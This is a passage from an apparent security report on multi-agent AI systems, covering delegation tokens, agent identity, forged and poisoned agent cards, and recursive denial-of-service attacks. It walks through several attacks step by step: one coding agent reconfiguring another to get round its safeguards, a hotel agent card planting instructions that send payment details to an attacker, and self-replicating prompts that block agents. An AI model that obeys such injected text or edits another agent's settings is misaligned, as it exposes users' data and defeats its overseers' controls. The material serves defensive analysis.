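In the simplest design, all the agents log in through one shared service account. Karp explains on a mailing list of the web-standards body W3C that a service with only its own credential to present needs permission to read anything that any user might specify. This violates least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the rights its job requires. The database would release the customer list, and also the salaries if the email contained a request for them, and the log would show only the shared account.

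The company could instead configure the orchestrator to pass Anna's own token to the other agents. The database then blocks access to the salaries, because Anna isn't allowed to read them. It still releases the customer list, and the log lists Anna as the requester. The mail reader, which needs only the mailbox, also holds a token that opens everything Anna can open. An attacker who stole that token wouldn't need the orchestrator or the records agent.

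Under token exchange, the orchestrator trades Anna's token for a narrower one for each agent. The mail reader's token works only for the mailbox, and the records agent's token can only be used to read invoices. Both expire within minutes. If the records agent tries to read the customer list, the database rejects the request.

This refusal depends on what sets the token's rights, and when. If a fixed program set them from Anna's request before any agent opened the email, the supplier's demand fails. If the orchestrator's model sets them after reading the summary, it can request a token that also covers the customer list. The request would pass the authorisation server's checks, because Anna may read the list and the orchestrator may act for her, and the server would issue the token.

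One drawback of choosing the rights in advance is that some invoice queries require customer records, and the agent would then have to stop and ask Anna.

### OAuth Token Exchange

The standard for such trades is RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. In the example network, an exchange would go as follows:

1. The orchestrator sends the authorisation server Anna's token, called the subject token. It can add a token of its own, called the actor token, and say where it wants to use the new token and with which rights.
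2. The server validates the tokens and applies the company's policy.
3. If the request passes, the server returns a new token. The one in the standard's main example lasts 60 seconds.

The new token can take two forms. Under what the standard calls impersonation, it identifies only Anna, so the database can't distinguish the orchestrator from her. Unlike the abuse of the same name, this arrangement has the company's approval. Under delegation, the token identifies both Anna and the agent acting for her.

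An exchange can narrow the rights, but the standard doesn't require it to. A careless request can add unneeded rights, because a token with several rights for several services carries every right at every service. Suppose the orchestrator needs to read the customer database and write to the ticket system. If it requests one token with "read" and "write" for both services, it gets four rights, including the right to change customer records. Two separate exchanges would give it only the two it needs.

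The exchange normally leaves the original token valid and creates no close link between it and the new one. If the company discovers the fraud and revokes Anna's token, the tokens derived from it may keep working until they expire. Companies can also choose whether the authorisation server authenticates the program that requests an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

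### What the "act" claim records

A claim is a piece of information inside a token. In a delegation token, the "act" claim identifies the party that is acting for the subject. If the orchestrator gets a token to act for Anna, and the records agent exchanges that token for one of its own, the new token can contain the whole history:

```
"sub": "anna",
"act": {
  "sub": "records-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
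}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Under the standard, a service must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it makes access decisions. Earlier actors are "informational only". The database may therefore consider Anna and the records agent when it decides on the request, but not the orchestrator. Investigators can still use the orchestrator's entry to trace the request later.

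A company might want its database to refuse any request that has passed through another company's agent. Under RFC 8693, the database couldn't base that refusal on the earlier actors nested in the token, so the authorisation server would have to apply the rule when it issued the token. The standard also defines a "may_act" claim, which names a party that may act for the subject.

Two Internet-Drafts are intended to make delegation chains more useful. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six profiles for preserving and checking a chain across several exchanges. Some profiles disclose every actor, while others disclose only part of the chain or only the current actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token.

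Even a complete and verified delegation chain wouldn't lead the company to the supplier. The chain shows how authority passed from Anna to the orchestrator and then to the records agent, but the demand for the customer list came to the orchestrator from the supplier, through the mail reader. The supplier delegated nothing, so neither it nor the mail reader appears in the records agent's token. To find the email, the company would also need provenance for the text the orchestrator read.

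### Tokens that the holder can only narrow

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server at each hop. Another kind of token lets the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone, but not remove existing ones. The best-known design is the macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014.

The database starts with a secret key k and gives the token an identifier n. It computes the signature

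s₀ = H(k, n),

where H is a keyed hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Before passing the token on, the orchestrator adds a condition c₁, such as "only this supplier's invoices", and computes a new signature,

s₁ = H(s₀, c₁).

It gives the records agent n, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The records agent can add a second condition c₂, such as "only until 3 p.m.", and compute s₂ = H(s₁, c₂). It can't remove c₁, because it would need s₀ to produce a valid signature without c₁. The database has k, so it can repeat the whole calculation. It grants a request only if the final signature matches and the request meets every condition.

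Suppose the original token allowed the set of actions R, and the two conditions allow C₁ and C₂. The token now allows

R ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂,

which can't be larger than R, however many agents add conditions.

This guarantee applies to each token, not to each agent. If the records agent holds a token from Anna for invoices and another from the marketing department for the customer list, it has both rights and is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. The orchestrator also keeps its broader token, and nothing forces a compromised agent to narrow a token before passing it on. The database must also be able to check a token's conditions, and while it can check a supplier's number, it can't check whether Anna would have approved.

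### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from many companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Drift stored these tokens because customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of their clients and support cases, and sometimes to other services.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, and that they downloaded code and other content and added a guest user there. They later entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how they got into the GitHub account.

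Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of what followed:

- From 8 August at the earliest until at least 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce. They then searched it for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords.
- On 9 August, they used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
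- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens.
- On 28 August, Google warned customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, according to The Hacker News, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. Neither figure is a count of victims, because the first covers possible exposure and the second includes only companies that confirmed it publicly.

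None of these accounts describes a prompt injection. The attackers did not need one, because Salesforce received valid tokens for a connection its customers had approved. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

The compromise still spread from the GitHub account to Drift's cloud environment and then to customers' Salesforce data, where the attackers looked for credentials for other systems. Revoking Drift's tokens ended access through Drift, but it didn't invalidate credentials such as an AWS key in a stolen support case, so customers had to find and replace those themselves.

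Short-lived tokens alone might not have prevented the theft. The attackers also took refresh tokens, which last longer and let the holder obtain new access tokens. A product that works while its users are away usually needs a similar long-lived credential. Jones and colleagues expect an authorisation server not to issue refresh tokens in a typical token exchange, but make an exception for work with no user present. A product like Drift therefore needs to store its refresh tokens securely, even if every other token expires within a minute. Salesloft says in its notice that it replaced its credentials, shortened sessions on internal systems and reduced privileges to what each function needs.

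### An email address as proof of identity

In October 2025 Costello, the AppOmni researcher who had made Now Assist agents recruit each other through an injected support ticket, found a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) that let an attacker act as any ServiceNow user without logging in.

Outside programs, such as a company's chatbot in Slack, can reach ServiceNow's chatbot through the Virtual Agent API. The outside program proves its identity with a secret, and ServiceNow then links the person using it to a ServiceNow account. According to AppOmni, when ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it shipped them with the same secret on every customer's system and let them link a person to an account by email address alone. An attacker who knew the secret could therefore impersonate any user whose email address they knew, without passing multi-factor authentication or single sign-on.

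By itself, this would have had limited effects. The older chatbot followed fixed scripts, and its replies went to an address outside the attacker's control. At worst, an attacker could have sent the support staff a deceptive request in a colleague's name. The AI agents made the flaw much more serious. In Costello's demonstration, the attack had four stages:

1. The attacker claimed an administrator's email address.
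2. The request reached an internal component that could run any active AI agent the impersonated user had permission to use, even if nobody had deployed that agent to a chat channel.
3. The attacker chose a record-management agent that came with the product and had the same identifier on every customer's system. It could create records in any table.
4. The agent created a new user account and gave it the administrator role.

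The attacker didn't know the new account's identifier, which was needed to assign the role, because they couldn't see the agent's replies. But they could ask for both steps in one request, because the agent had the identifier after creating the account and could use it to assign the role, which a scripted chatbot couldn't have done.

ServiceNow required a login for the interface it had built for agent-to-agent requests. But that interface fed into the same queue as the Virtual Agent API, which required only the shared secret, so the attacker could get around an otherwise sound login requirement by using that API.

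The agent carried out a request that ServiceNow had identified as an administrator's, so the attack did not require a model to misjudge an outsider's text. GCVE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-12420* classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges. That describes the powerful agent better than the false login, although the full attack required both.

ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, a week after AppOmni's report, and it also removed the record-management agent. The flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence at that time that anyone had exploited it. The demonstration supports the view that a familiar login flaw can do much more damage when an AI agent with broad tools accepts the requests. AppOmni goes further and calls the flaw the most severe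 AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells protection for such systems and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

### One coding agent that reconfigures another

Developers sometimes run two coding agents on the same project, for instance so that one can review the other's code. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, shows how a compromise of one can reach the other through configuration files. In the demonstration, the agents were GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code:

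1. An indirect prompt injection takes over Copilot while it works on the project.
2. Copilot adds a malicious MCP server to Claude Code's configuration. It can also change the instructions that Claude Code reads.
3. When the developer next uses Claude Code, it loads the changed configuration and runs the attacker's code.
4. Claude Code can then change Copilot's configuration in return.

Rehberger had previously shown that some coding agents could turn off their own safeguards by editing their settings, and their developers responded by restricting such edits. Willison (2025) points out that running several agents in the same place brings the vulnerability back, because an agent that can't edit its own settings may still be able to edit another's.

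Copilot is a confused deputy here, because it uses its legitimate right to write files on behalf of whoever wrote the injected text. The two agents don't have to exchange a message or a token. They run under the same developer's account, so the operating system doesn't treat Claude Code's settings as off limits to Copilot.

Microsoft didn't consider the report severe enough for an immediate fix, though Rehberger says the company might improve its protections. He recommends that agents propose changes to configuration files before making them, and that developers isolate each agent's configuration from the others. His post demonstrates the attack but gives no success rates. Kaplan (2026) arrived at the same technique independently and argues in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that it remains effective even as agents get better at protecting their own settings.

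### The case for agent identity

One response to these attacks is to give every agent its own verifiable identity and record whose authority it is using. South and colleagues argue for this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their design extends OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect. It uses one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and limits what the agent may do. They also propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that a program can enforce and an auditor can read.

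Such a design would prevent some of the abuses in this section and limit others. ServiceNow's flaw depended on a secret that every customer shared and on an unverified email address. A separate, properly checked identity for each connection would have removed both. Separate operating-system accounts for Copilot and Claude Code would let a developer deny each agent access to the other's settings. Stolen tokens become harder to use if the service requires whoever presents them to prove they hold a private key, although thieves who reach the system holding the tokens may find the keys there too.

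Separate identities also help after an attack. The company in the supplier case could start with the records agent's requests on the day of the email, whereas with a shared account it would have to examine everything any of its agents had done. It could also suspend one agent without stopping the rest. Signed agent cards partly extend separate identities to agents from other companies. A reliable record of the delegation chain would also let a company limit how many times agents may pass a task on.

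### A compromised agent with valid credentials

Checking identity gives much less protection against a confused deputy. An injection changes the text in an agent's context but not its keys or program, so the agent still authenticates correctly. Attestation, which checks what program is running before giving it an identity, doesn't solve this either. It could confirm that the company's genuine orchestrator requested the customer list, but not whether the request came from Anna's instructions or the supplier's email.

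If a service required the agent to state the purpose of each request, a compromised agent would write that statement too. The orchestrator might accurately state that it requested the list to settle the invoice query, because the model had treated the supplier's demand as part of that job. A separate program could compare the request with Anna's original words, but this would check the task rather than the agent's identity.

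An agent can also authenticate properly to every service and still take orders from the wrong people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email, Discord access and the ability to run commands. The failures included agents obeying people who weren't their owners and weaknesses that allowed identity spoofing. Verifying the agent's identity doesn't prevent these failures unless the program also verifies the person giving the orders and enforces limits on what that person may ask for.

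So strong identity isn't enough by itself, but it limits the harm a successful injection can do. If the records agent can read only invoices during Anna's task, an injection can reveal only invoices. How much this helps depends on how well the company can predict what the task will require, which is easy for a routine invoice query and much harder for a general assistant that may need almost anything.

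### What companies and standards bodies have adopted

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on these problems in February 2026. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. It would cover how to identify agents, authorise them and link their actions to particular users. It would also track where their prompts and other input came from, which the "act" claim can't do.

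The paper leaves many of the hardest questions open, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and what could limit the damage after a prompt injection. It also leaves open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. This matters for networks where an orchestrator creates subagents and discards them minutes later.

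The concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a 10 November talk on NIST's next steps. The consultancy IDMWORKS reports that NIST also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, whose research subjects include agent authentication and identity. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with example systems, which companies would not be obliged to follow.

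Adoption is furthest along in connections between agents and tools. Booth and colleagues describe OAuth as MCP's primary method of authorising access, and RFC 8693 is a Proposed Standard, so a company can already build the exchange from Anna's example. The proposals for verifying a whole delegation chain are still drafts.

NIST's first effort covers only agents inside an organisation, which can observe and control them. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It would cover the orchestrator and the records agent, but not an unfamiliar travel agent that connects over A2A.

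## Fake agents, false agent cards and registries

A2A exists largely to let companies use agents they have never dealt with before. Suppose the invented company's travel agent goes out of service and the orchestrator has to find another. It can collect candidates, read their operators' descriptions of them, and send one an employee's trip details without a person reviewing the choice.

An agent gets its first task in four steps, and an attacker can interfere with each:

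1. **Registration.** An operator publishes a description of its agent on its own web domain or in a registry, which is a catalogue of agents. An attacker can register an agent under another company's name. One party can also register many agents that appear independent, which is a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the idea to a 2002 paper by Douceur and warns that it can distort any process that treats the number of agents as a signal.
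2. **Discovery.** The orchestrator gathers descriptions of agents that might do the job. An attacker can forge a reply. In an example from *Agentic AI Security* (2025), an agent looks for an email summariser and a forged response leads it to a malicious one.
3. **Selection.** The orchestrator's model compares the descriptions and picks an agent. An attacker can exaggerate an agent's skills or put instructions for the model in the description. The second method is called agent card poisoning.
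4. **Invocation.** The orchestrator sends the task, and a different program may answer. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that recognise an agent only by its position in the workflow, so they accept any program that responds there. In 45 recorded runs, agents repeated failed tool calls without checking that they had reached the same endpoint. This is a missing check, not a record of attacks.

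### What an agent card contains

An A2A operator publishes its agent card as agent-card.json in a standard "well-known" folder on its web domain. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that version 1.0 defines 14 fields. Eight are required: the agent's name, description, version, interfaces (including its address), technical capabilities, default input formats, default output formats and skills. Each skill has a name and description, and may have tags and example requests.

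Much of this is free text, which the orchestrator's program copies into the model's context. A2A has no shared definitions of skills, so, as Ghumare points out, a model or the company's own routing rules must match each task to an agent.

The six optional fields include the signatures and the security schemes. The security schemes tell callers how to authenticate, and an operator can omit them to offer its agent to anyone. They protect the remote agent from its callers but don't help a caller check whether the agent is genuine. To check that, the caller can use the encrypted connection, which identifies the domain it has reached, and the card's signature if there is one.

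Signing a card works as follows:

1. The publisher arranges the card's contents in a standard order with standard spacing, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes.
2. It signs those bytes with a private key and adds the signature to the card, along with an identifier for the key.
3. The client arranges the contents in the same way, obtains the matching public key and checks the signature.

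If someone changes the agent's address after the publisher signs the card, the signature check fails. But an attacker can write a new card, sign it with a new key and direct the client to the matching public key, and the check will pass. Ghumare therefore separates the card's integrity from the publisher's identity, which the client has to judge for itself. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that the client needs a policy on which issuers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a key or card is revoked.

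Under A2A 1.0, publishers "may" sign cards and clients "should" verify any signatures they find. In internet standards, "may" makes something optional and "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, so a client can accept unsigned cards and still follow the specification. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately (AG2's *Card Signing*), so a publisher can sign its cards without any client checking them.

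### Near-identical cards

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick out a genuine agent card from near copies. The model had to choose one of ten cards for a task. Each copy differed from the genuine card in one field. For example, one had a Cyrillic letter in the agent's name, another had an address on a different domain, and another had a version number one step higher.

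Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok 4, chose a copy in about 82% of trials on average. A model choosing at random among ten cards would pick a copy 90% of the time, so the 82% rate does not show that the attack was very successful. The basic instructions also asked only for a card that could do the task, and nearly all the cards described the same abilities.

In a further test, the researchers varied the number of copies.

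| Copies alongside the genuine card | Model chose a copy | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

Most of the rise is what one would expect if the model couldn't tell the cards apart, though Li and colleagues treat it as evidence that even a few more copies make discovery fail almost every time. That is still a problem, because an attacker can then get a larger share of the work by registering more copies.

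The cards in this benchmark had no signatures, so the results don't show how much signatures would help. A fixed program could reject a card with the wrong address, but only if it had the right one on record. The company might have that for an old supplier, but not for a travel agent it has just discovered. The weakness also appears outside A2A. On ANP, a similar protocol, the models chose copies in 98% of trials.

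### An agent that claims it can do everything

An attacker can write an unusually attractive agent card instead of imitating another agent. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a 2025 demonstration by SpiderLabs, then Trustwave's security research team. The researcher set up a host agent with four dummy agents. One repeated the user's words, one gave the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth agent's card contained a claim that it could do everything well and an instruction to the host to always choose it.

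The researcher then asked for the value of one pound in dollars. The model's reasoning identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent, but the model chose the fourth agent because of its supposed versatility and priority.

This was a single question to an unnamed model, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. It also doesn't separate the effect of the exaggeration from that of the order, because the card contained both and the model's reasoning mentioned both. A better test would compare a card containing only the exaggeration with one containing only the order.

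In the researcher's scenario, an attacker who has already broken into one minor agent rewrites its card with exaggerated claims to attract tasks that would normally go to other agents. This can give the attacker access to most of the network's work. The attacker can then read users' data or return false answers, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate.

Exaggeration is also hard to prohibit. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues count unsupported performance figures and phrases like "industry-leading" as ranking manipulation. Honest companies use the same language in advertisements, and to ban it, a registry's operators would have to decide which claims have enough support.

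### Instructions hidden in a hotel agent's card

In March 2026 Keysight, a company that sells testing products, published a study of a host agent that arranges hotel bookings. The host could send data to any web address, run Python code and delegate tasks to other agents. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes the attack in this order:

1. The host collects the cards of all the remote agents before any user makes a request. The description in the hotel agent's card contains malicious instructions.
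2. A user asks for a booking and provides a name, destination, dates and payment card details.
3. The host puts the request, all the stored cards and a list of its tools into one context, and asks the model for a plan.
4. The model plans to send the full booking details to the attacker's address first and only then delegate the booking to the hotel agent.
5. The host carries out the plan with its own approved tools.

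Keysight doesn't name the model or give a success rate. It has a commercial interest in the subject, because it added the attack to CyPerf, a product it sells to companies for testing their defences. The study includes captures of the network traffic at each stage, which are reasonable evidence that the attack worked at least once.

Keysight's scenario probably understates what a poisoned card can do, because a malicious hotel agent would receive many of the booking details anyway when the host delegated the task to it. The attacker gains more if the poisoned card belongs to an agent that the host would never choose for the job. Because the host gave the model every stored card, a weather agent's card might have been enough to steal a hotel guest's payment details, though Keysight didn't test this.

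The orchestrator in the invented company could avoid part of the problem by using a program to shortlist travel agents before the model reads any cards. It could also keep employees' details out of the context until the model has chosen an agent. Instructions in a card could then expose less data, though they could still influence the choice.

### Screening cards before use

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort agent card attacks into ten kinds. Some are harder to spot than a direct instruction. In skill chaining, for example, each skill looks harmless, but together they give the agent powers it shouldn't have. Other cards contain a request to the automatic reviewer for a favourable verdict.

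The SecCard screening system first checks whether an agent card follows the A2A format. A fixed program then looks for suspicious wording and structure, and a language model judges the card's meaning. With the best model, this last stage caught 97.0% of the attacks that researchers inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of invented cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks, so a company that used whichever model it already had might get poor protection.

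Suppose a registry receives 10,000 cards and 100 of them are malicious. At the best rates, SecCard would flag 97 malicious cards and 168 harmless ones. Staff would have to review only 265 cards instead of 10,000, but automatically rejecting every flagged card would mostly exclude honest operators.

A screening system that reads only the card also can't tell whether a plausible claim is true. Two travel agents may offer hotel bookings in the same words, even if only one makes the bookings.

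### Mass registration on Moltbook

Registering agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, was so easy that the number of agents meant very little. In February 2026 the cloud-security company Wiz reported that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 each. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program because the site didn't limit the rate of registration. The site also couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person posting through a script.

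The average doesn't show how the agents were distributed among owners, so a few owners may have registered most of them. It also doesn't show that those owners meant to deceive anyone. But a reader who took 1,000 agreeing agents for 1,000 independent opinions could have been looking at the work of one person. In the search for mind viruses, the seven accounts that kept an invitation going were probably a small example of this.

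Wiz also found that attackers could take over existing agents without registering new ones. Moltbook's web pages contained a database key. Such keys can safely be public if the database has rules about who may read each record, but Moltbook's database lacked those rules. Anyone with the key could read the authentication tokens of all 1.5 million agents and act as any of them. They could also read 35,000 email addresses, as well as private messages, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services.

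Wiz contacted the site's maintainer on 31 January, and the first fix followed less than two hours later. Outsiders could still change public posts after that fix, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. An attacker could have inserted malicious instructions into posts that thousands of agents were reading, under the names of agents they already followed. The maintainer closed the last known gap about three hours after Wiz made contact. Wiz doesn't report any malicious use of the database.

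A limit of ten agents per owner would have capped 17,000 owners at 170,000 agents. An attacker could get around it by creating more owner accounts, so the limit also needs a reliable check on owners. With a registration fee of one dollar per agent, 1.5 million agents would have cost $1.5 million, but an attacker who needed only ten copies of a travel agent's card would have paid $10.

### What the remedies prove

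Two cases show the limits of each remedy. In the first, a travel agent uses its real name but can't make the bookings it advertises. In the second, an attacker takes over an honest travel agent a month after the company starts using it.

| Remedy | What it proves | Does it expose the false skills? | Does it expose the later compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed card | The holder of a certain key approved the card | No, the operator can sign false claims | No, if the card stays the same |
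| Domain-bound name | The operator controls the domain | No | No, if the attacker uses the same domain |
| Naming service | The name belongs to a certain address or key | No | Only after someone withdraws the entry |
| Curated registry | A reviewer accepted the agent on a certain date | Yes, if the reviewer tested the skills | Only at the next review |
| Attestation | A certain program is running | Only if someone has tested that program | Yes, if the program changed, but not if only its context did |
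| Reputation | Some accounts gave the agent good ratings | Yes, after enough honest bad ratings | Only after new ratings outweigh the old ones |

Signatures and domain-bound names work well against impersonation. If the company already knows the travel agent's domain and key, an attacker can't replace the card without controlling both. However, an attacker who takes over the agent behind the card doesn't need to change the card. An attacker can also buy a similar domain name and get a valid certificate for it.

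Naming services would work for agents roughly as the domain name system does for websites, translating a stable name into a current address and perhaps a key. The orchestrator could then find an agent that had moved, and operators could withdraw a stolen name in one place. But somebody has to decide who gets each name, and *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) warns that central registries can become bottlenecks when agents work across organisations.

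*A2A Trust* (2026), an Internet-Draft, prohibits agent certificates that can issue further certificates. An agent with such a certificate could create any number of certified child agents without asking the registry, and all their certificates would pass the usual checks. Under the draft, even a correct certificate establishes only identity and gives the agent no permission to do anything.

### Testing skills and watching behaviour

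Someone has to use an agent to check the skills listed on its card. A registry could send a travel agent some test bookings and compare the results with the card. But the agent can behave well during the test and differently afterwards, and under A2A the client can't see its program. Attestation could show that the program is still the one the registry tested, but it doesn't cover what the agent has since read or remembered.

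Li and colleagues recommend combining attestation with monitoring that flags behaviour inconsistent with an agent's card. Their test suggests that the A2A project's demonstration software has no such monitoring. They placed one malicious agent, with a harmless-looking card, in a system running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, the system failed to recognise the agent as malicious. Its score on ordinary travel tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682, with similar falls in healthcare and finance.

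The agent's instructions were to inflate all numbers at least a hundredfold and to put a banner on every answer stating that the data was fabricated. This behavior was easy to spot, so the experiment is good evidence that nothing in the system was checking answers. It doesn't measure how well monitoring would catch an agent that tried to hide.

### Ratings from agents that may not exist

Reputation is attractive because it depends on what an agent has done, but the agents giving the ratings may all belong to the agent being rated. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for open agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, has had working registries since January 2026. One stores agents' identities, another stores feedback on them, and a third handles requests for independent checks of their work. Research cited in *AgentValve* (2026) found that the feedback rarely included even a claim of evidence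 that the two agents had dealt with each other, and that anyone could manipulate the scores very cheaply.

Requiring a proven transaction would make false ratings more expensive, but an attacker's agents can pay each other. *AgentValve* instead limits the value a group of agents can receive, based on how much honest agents are willing to risk on the group. If honest agents have extended a total of $100 of credit to an attacker's group, adding 1,000 agents that all vouch for each other leaves the limit at $100, because none of the new credit comes from outside the group.

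This limits the loss without anyone having to identify the fake agents, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers, who start with little or no credit too. It doesn't protect against the later compromise of a trusted agent, because whoever takes it over inherits its credit. On Moltbook, the exposed tokens would have given an attacker control of accounts with high scores, which is quicker than building a reputation with fake accounts.

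### The price of open discovery

With open discovery, the orchestrator may find a cheaper or better travel agent than any on a list chosen by staff. Small operators can also get work without first being admitted to a registry. These benefits depend on how many useful agents can be found. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public agent cards, or about one per 116,000 domains. Companies may run many more agents privately, but open discovery wouldn't find those.

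The benefit also has to outweigh the risk for each task. Suppose an agent found through open discovery saves the company $20 per booking compared with one from an approved list, but a booking with a malicious agent costs the company $5,000. Open discovery saves money overall only if fewer than one booking in 250 goes to a malicious agent. For looking up a public train timetable, the possible loss may be a few dollars, so the company can accept a much higher chance of getting a malicious agent.

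A company could therefore let its orchestrator look for unfamiliar agents when the request contains nothing confidential and a wrong answer is easy to notice. For passports, payments and customer records, a short list of agents that staff have tested seems better today, because the company would give up few public alternatives. It would still need to limit what those agents receive, because a listed agent can become malicious after testing.

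## Recursive delegation and denial of service

Even without receiving any confidential data, a malicious travel agent could harm the company by keeping the company's agents too busy to do useful work. Security engineers call this denial of service. The attacker may want to stop the system, or only to make its owner pay for a lot of pointless computing.

Delegation can turn a small request into a large amount of work. In recursive delegation, an agent passes part of its task to another agent, which may do the same. Okta, an identity software company, quotes the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, as calling this the "true power" of an agent ecosystem. An orchestrator doesn't need to know how to do every part of a job. But nobody knows beforehand how many agents the job will involve. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that this is because the sequence of tool calls depends on what the models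 read along the way.

Recursive delegation can fail in three ways:

- In a cycle, agents return a task to each other. The orchestrator asks the records agent which customer an invoice belongs to, and the records agent asks the orchestrator to decide.
- In a runaway tree, every agent splits its task into more subtasks, so the number of agents multiplies at each level.
- A blocking message tells each agent that reads it to repeat the message instead of working. It is a self-replicating prompt whose payload is the repetition itself.

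A filter that reads one message at a time will struggle to detect delegation cycles and trees. Agents normally send each other requests like "Please check this and report back", and a repeated request looks no different from the first. The problem is the number of messages or the route they take, and it is possible that no agent sees either. A blocking message does contain an odd instruction, but not an obviously harmful one.

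### How many calls a tree makes

Suppose each agent calls the model once and creates b subtasks, down to depth d, with the first agent at depth 0. The total number of calls is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

If each agent delegates three subtasks, a delegation tree with a depth of six makes 1,093 model calls, while one limited to a depth of three makes 40. Model providers charge by the token (a short piece of text, not a credential). At 10,000 tokens per call, the deeper tree uses about 10.9 million tokens and the shallower one 0.4 million. Two thirds of the deeper tree's calls are at its lowest level, so each further level roughly triples the bill.

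Because real agents vary in how many subtasks they create, *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) treats such trees as branching processes, which have the same threshold as the reproduction number. If agents create 0.9 subtasks on average, a request produces a tree that averages ten agents and then stops growing. At 1.1, the tree may never stop growing, so an attacker might need to raise the average only slightly.

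A cycle grows more slowly, but its token use can still accelerate. If every turn adds 500 tokens to a conversation that the next agent rereads in full, 100 turns use about 2.5 million tokens and 200 turns use about 10 million.

### Malfunction amplification

Agents in 2024 often got stuck even when nobody attacked them. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Breaking Agents* that an attacker could make this happen much more often, which they called malfunction amplification. They added an instruction to the user's request that told the agent to keep repeating its last action. In 144 simulated test cases, agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3% of their tasks without the attack and 59.4% with it. The failure rate rose from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2. These figures count unfinished tasks, so they don't measure how much computing the attack wasted.

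The same instruction worked less well when it arrived in outside content, succeeding 20% of the time in an email that a Gmail agent had to process and never in a data file. The researchers then gave the attacker control of one agent and measured the effect on the next. One Gmail agent sent another into a loop in 30% of tests, and a data-analysis agent did the same to a Gmail agent in 80%. So an agent that resists the attack can still pass it to a more susceptible one, although in these tests the attacker had direct access to the first agent.

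When Zhang and colleagues also asked the model whether the text was meant to cause a malfunction, it never flagged the looping instruction on its own and flagged only 20% of the complete requests that contained it. These models are now very old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### CORBA

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes contagious recursive blocking attacks, in which an agent that reads the blocking prompt sends it back to itself and on to its neighbours. The researchers counted an agent as blocked if, from some point on, it produced only the blocking response.

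They tested AutoGen and a similar framework, Camel, with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran ten trials per configuration, each starting from a random agent. For comparison, they used Zhang and colleagues' looping instruction, adding a request to make other agents do the same.

When all the agents shared one chat history, CORBA had a clear advantage over the simpler prompt only in groups of ten. Averaged over models and frameworks, it blocked 61% of agents in those groups, against 47% for the simpler prompt. It blocked slightly fewer than the simpler prompt in groups of three (80% against 83%) and five (72% against 74%). The paper's claim that CORBA outperforms the simpler prompt is better supported by the results for agents that could reach only certain others, which the table averages over the four models.

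| Arrangement of agents | Blocked by CORBA | Blocked by the simpler prompt | Turns until CORBA peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
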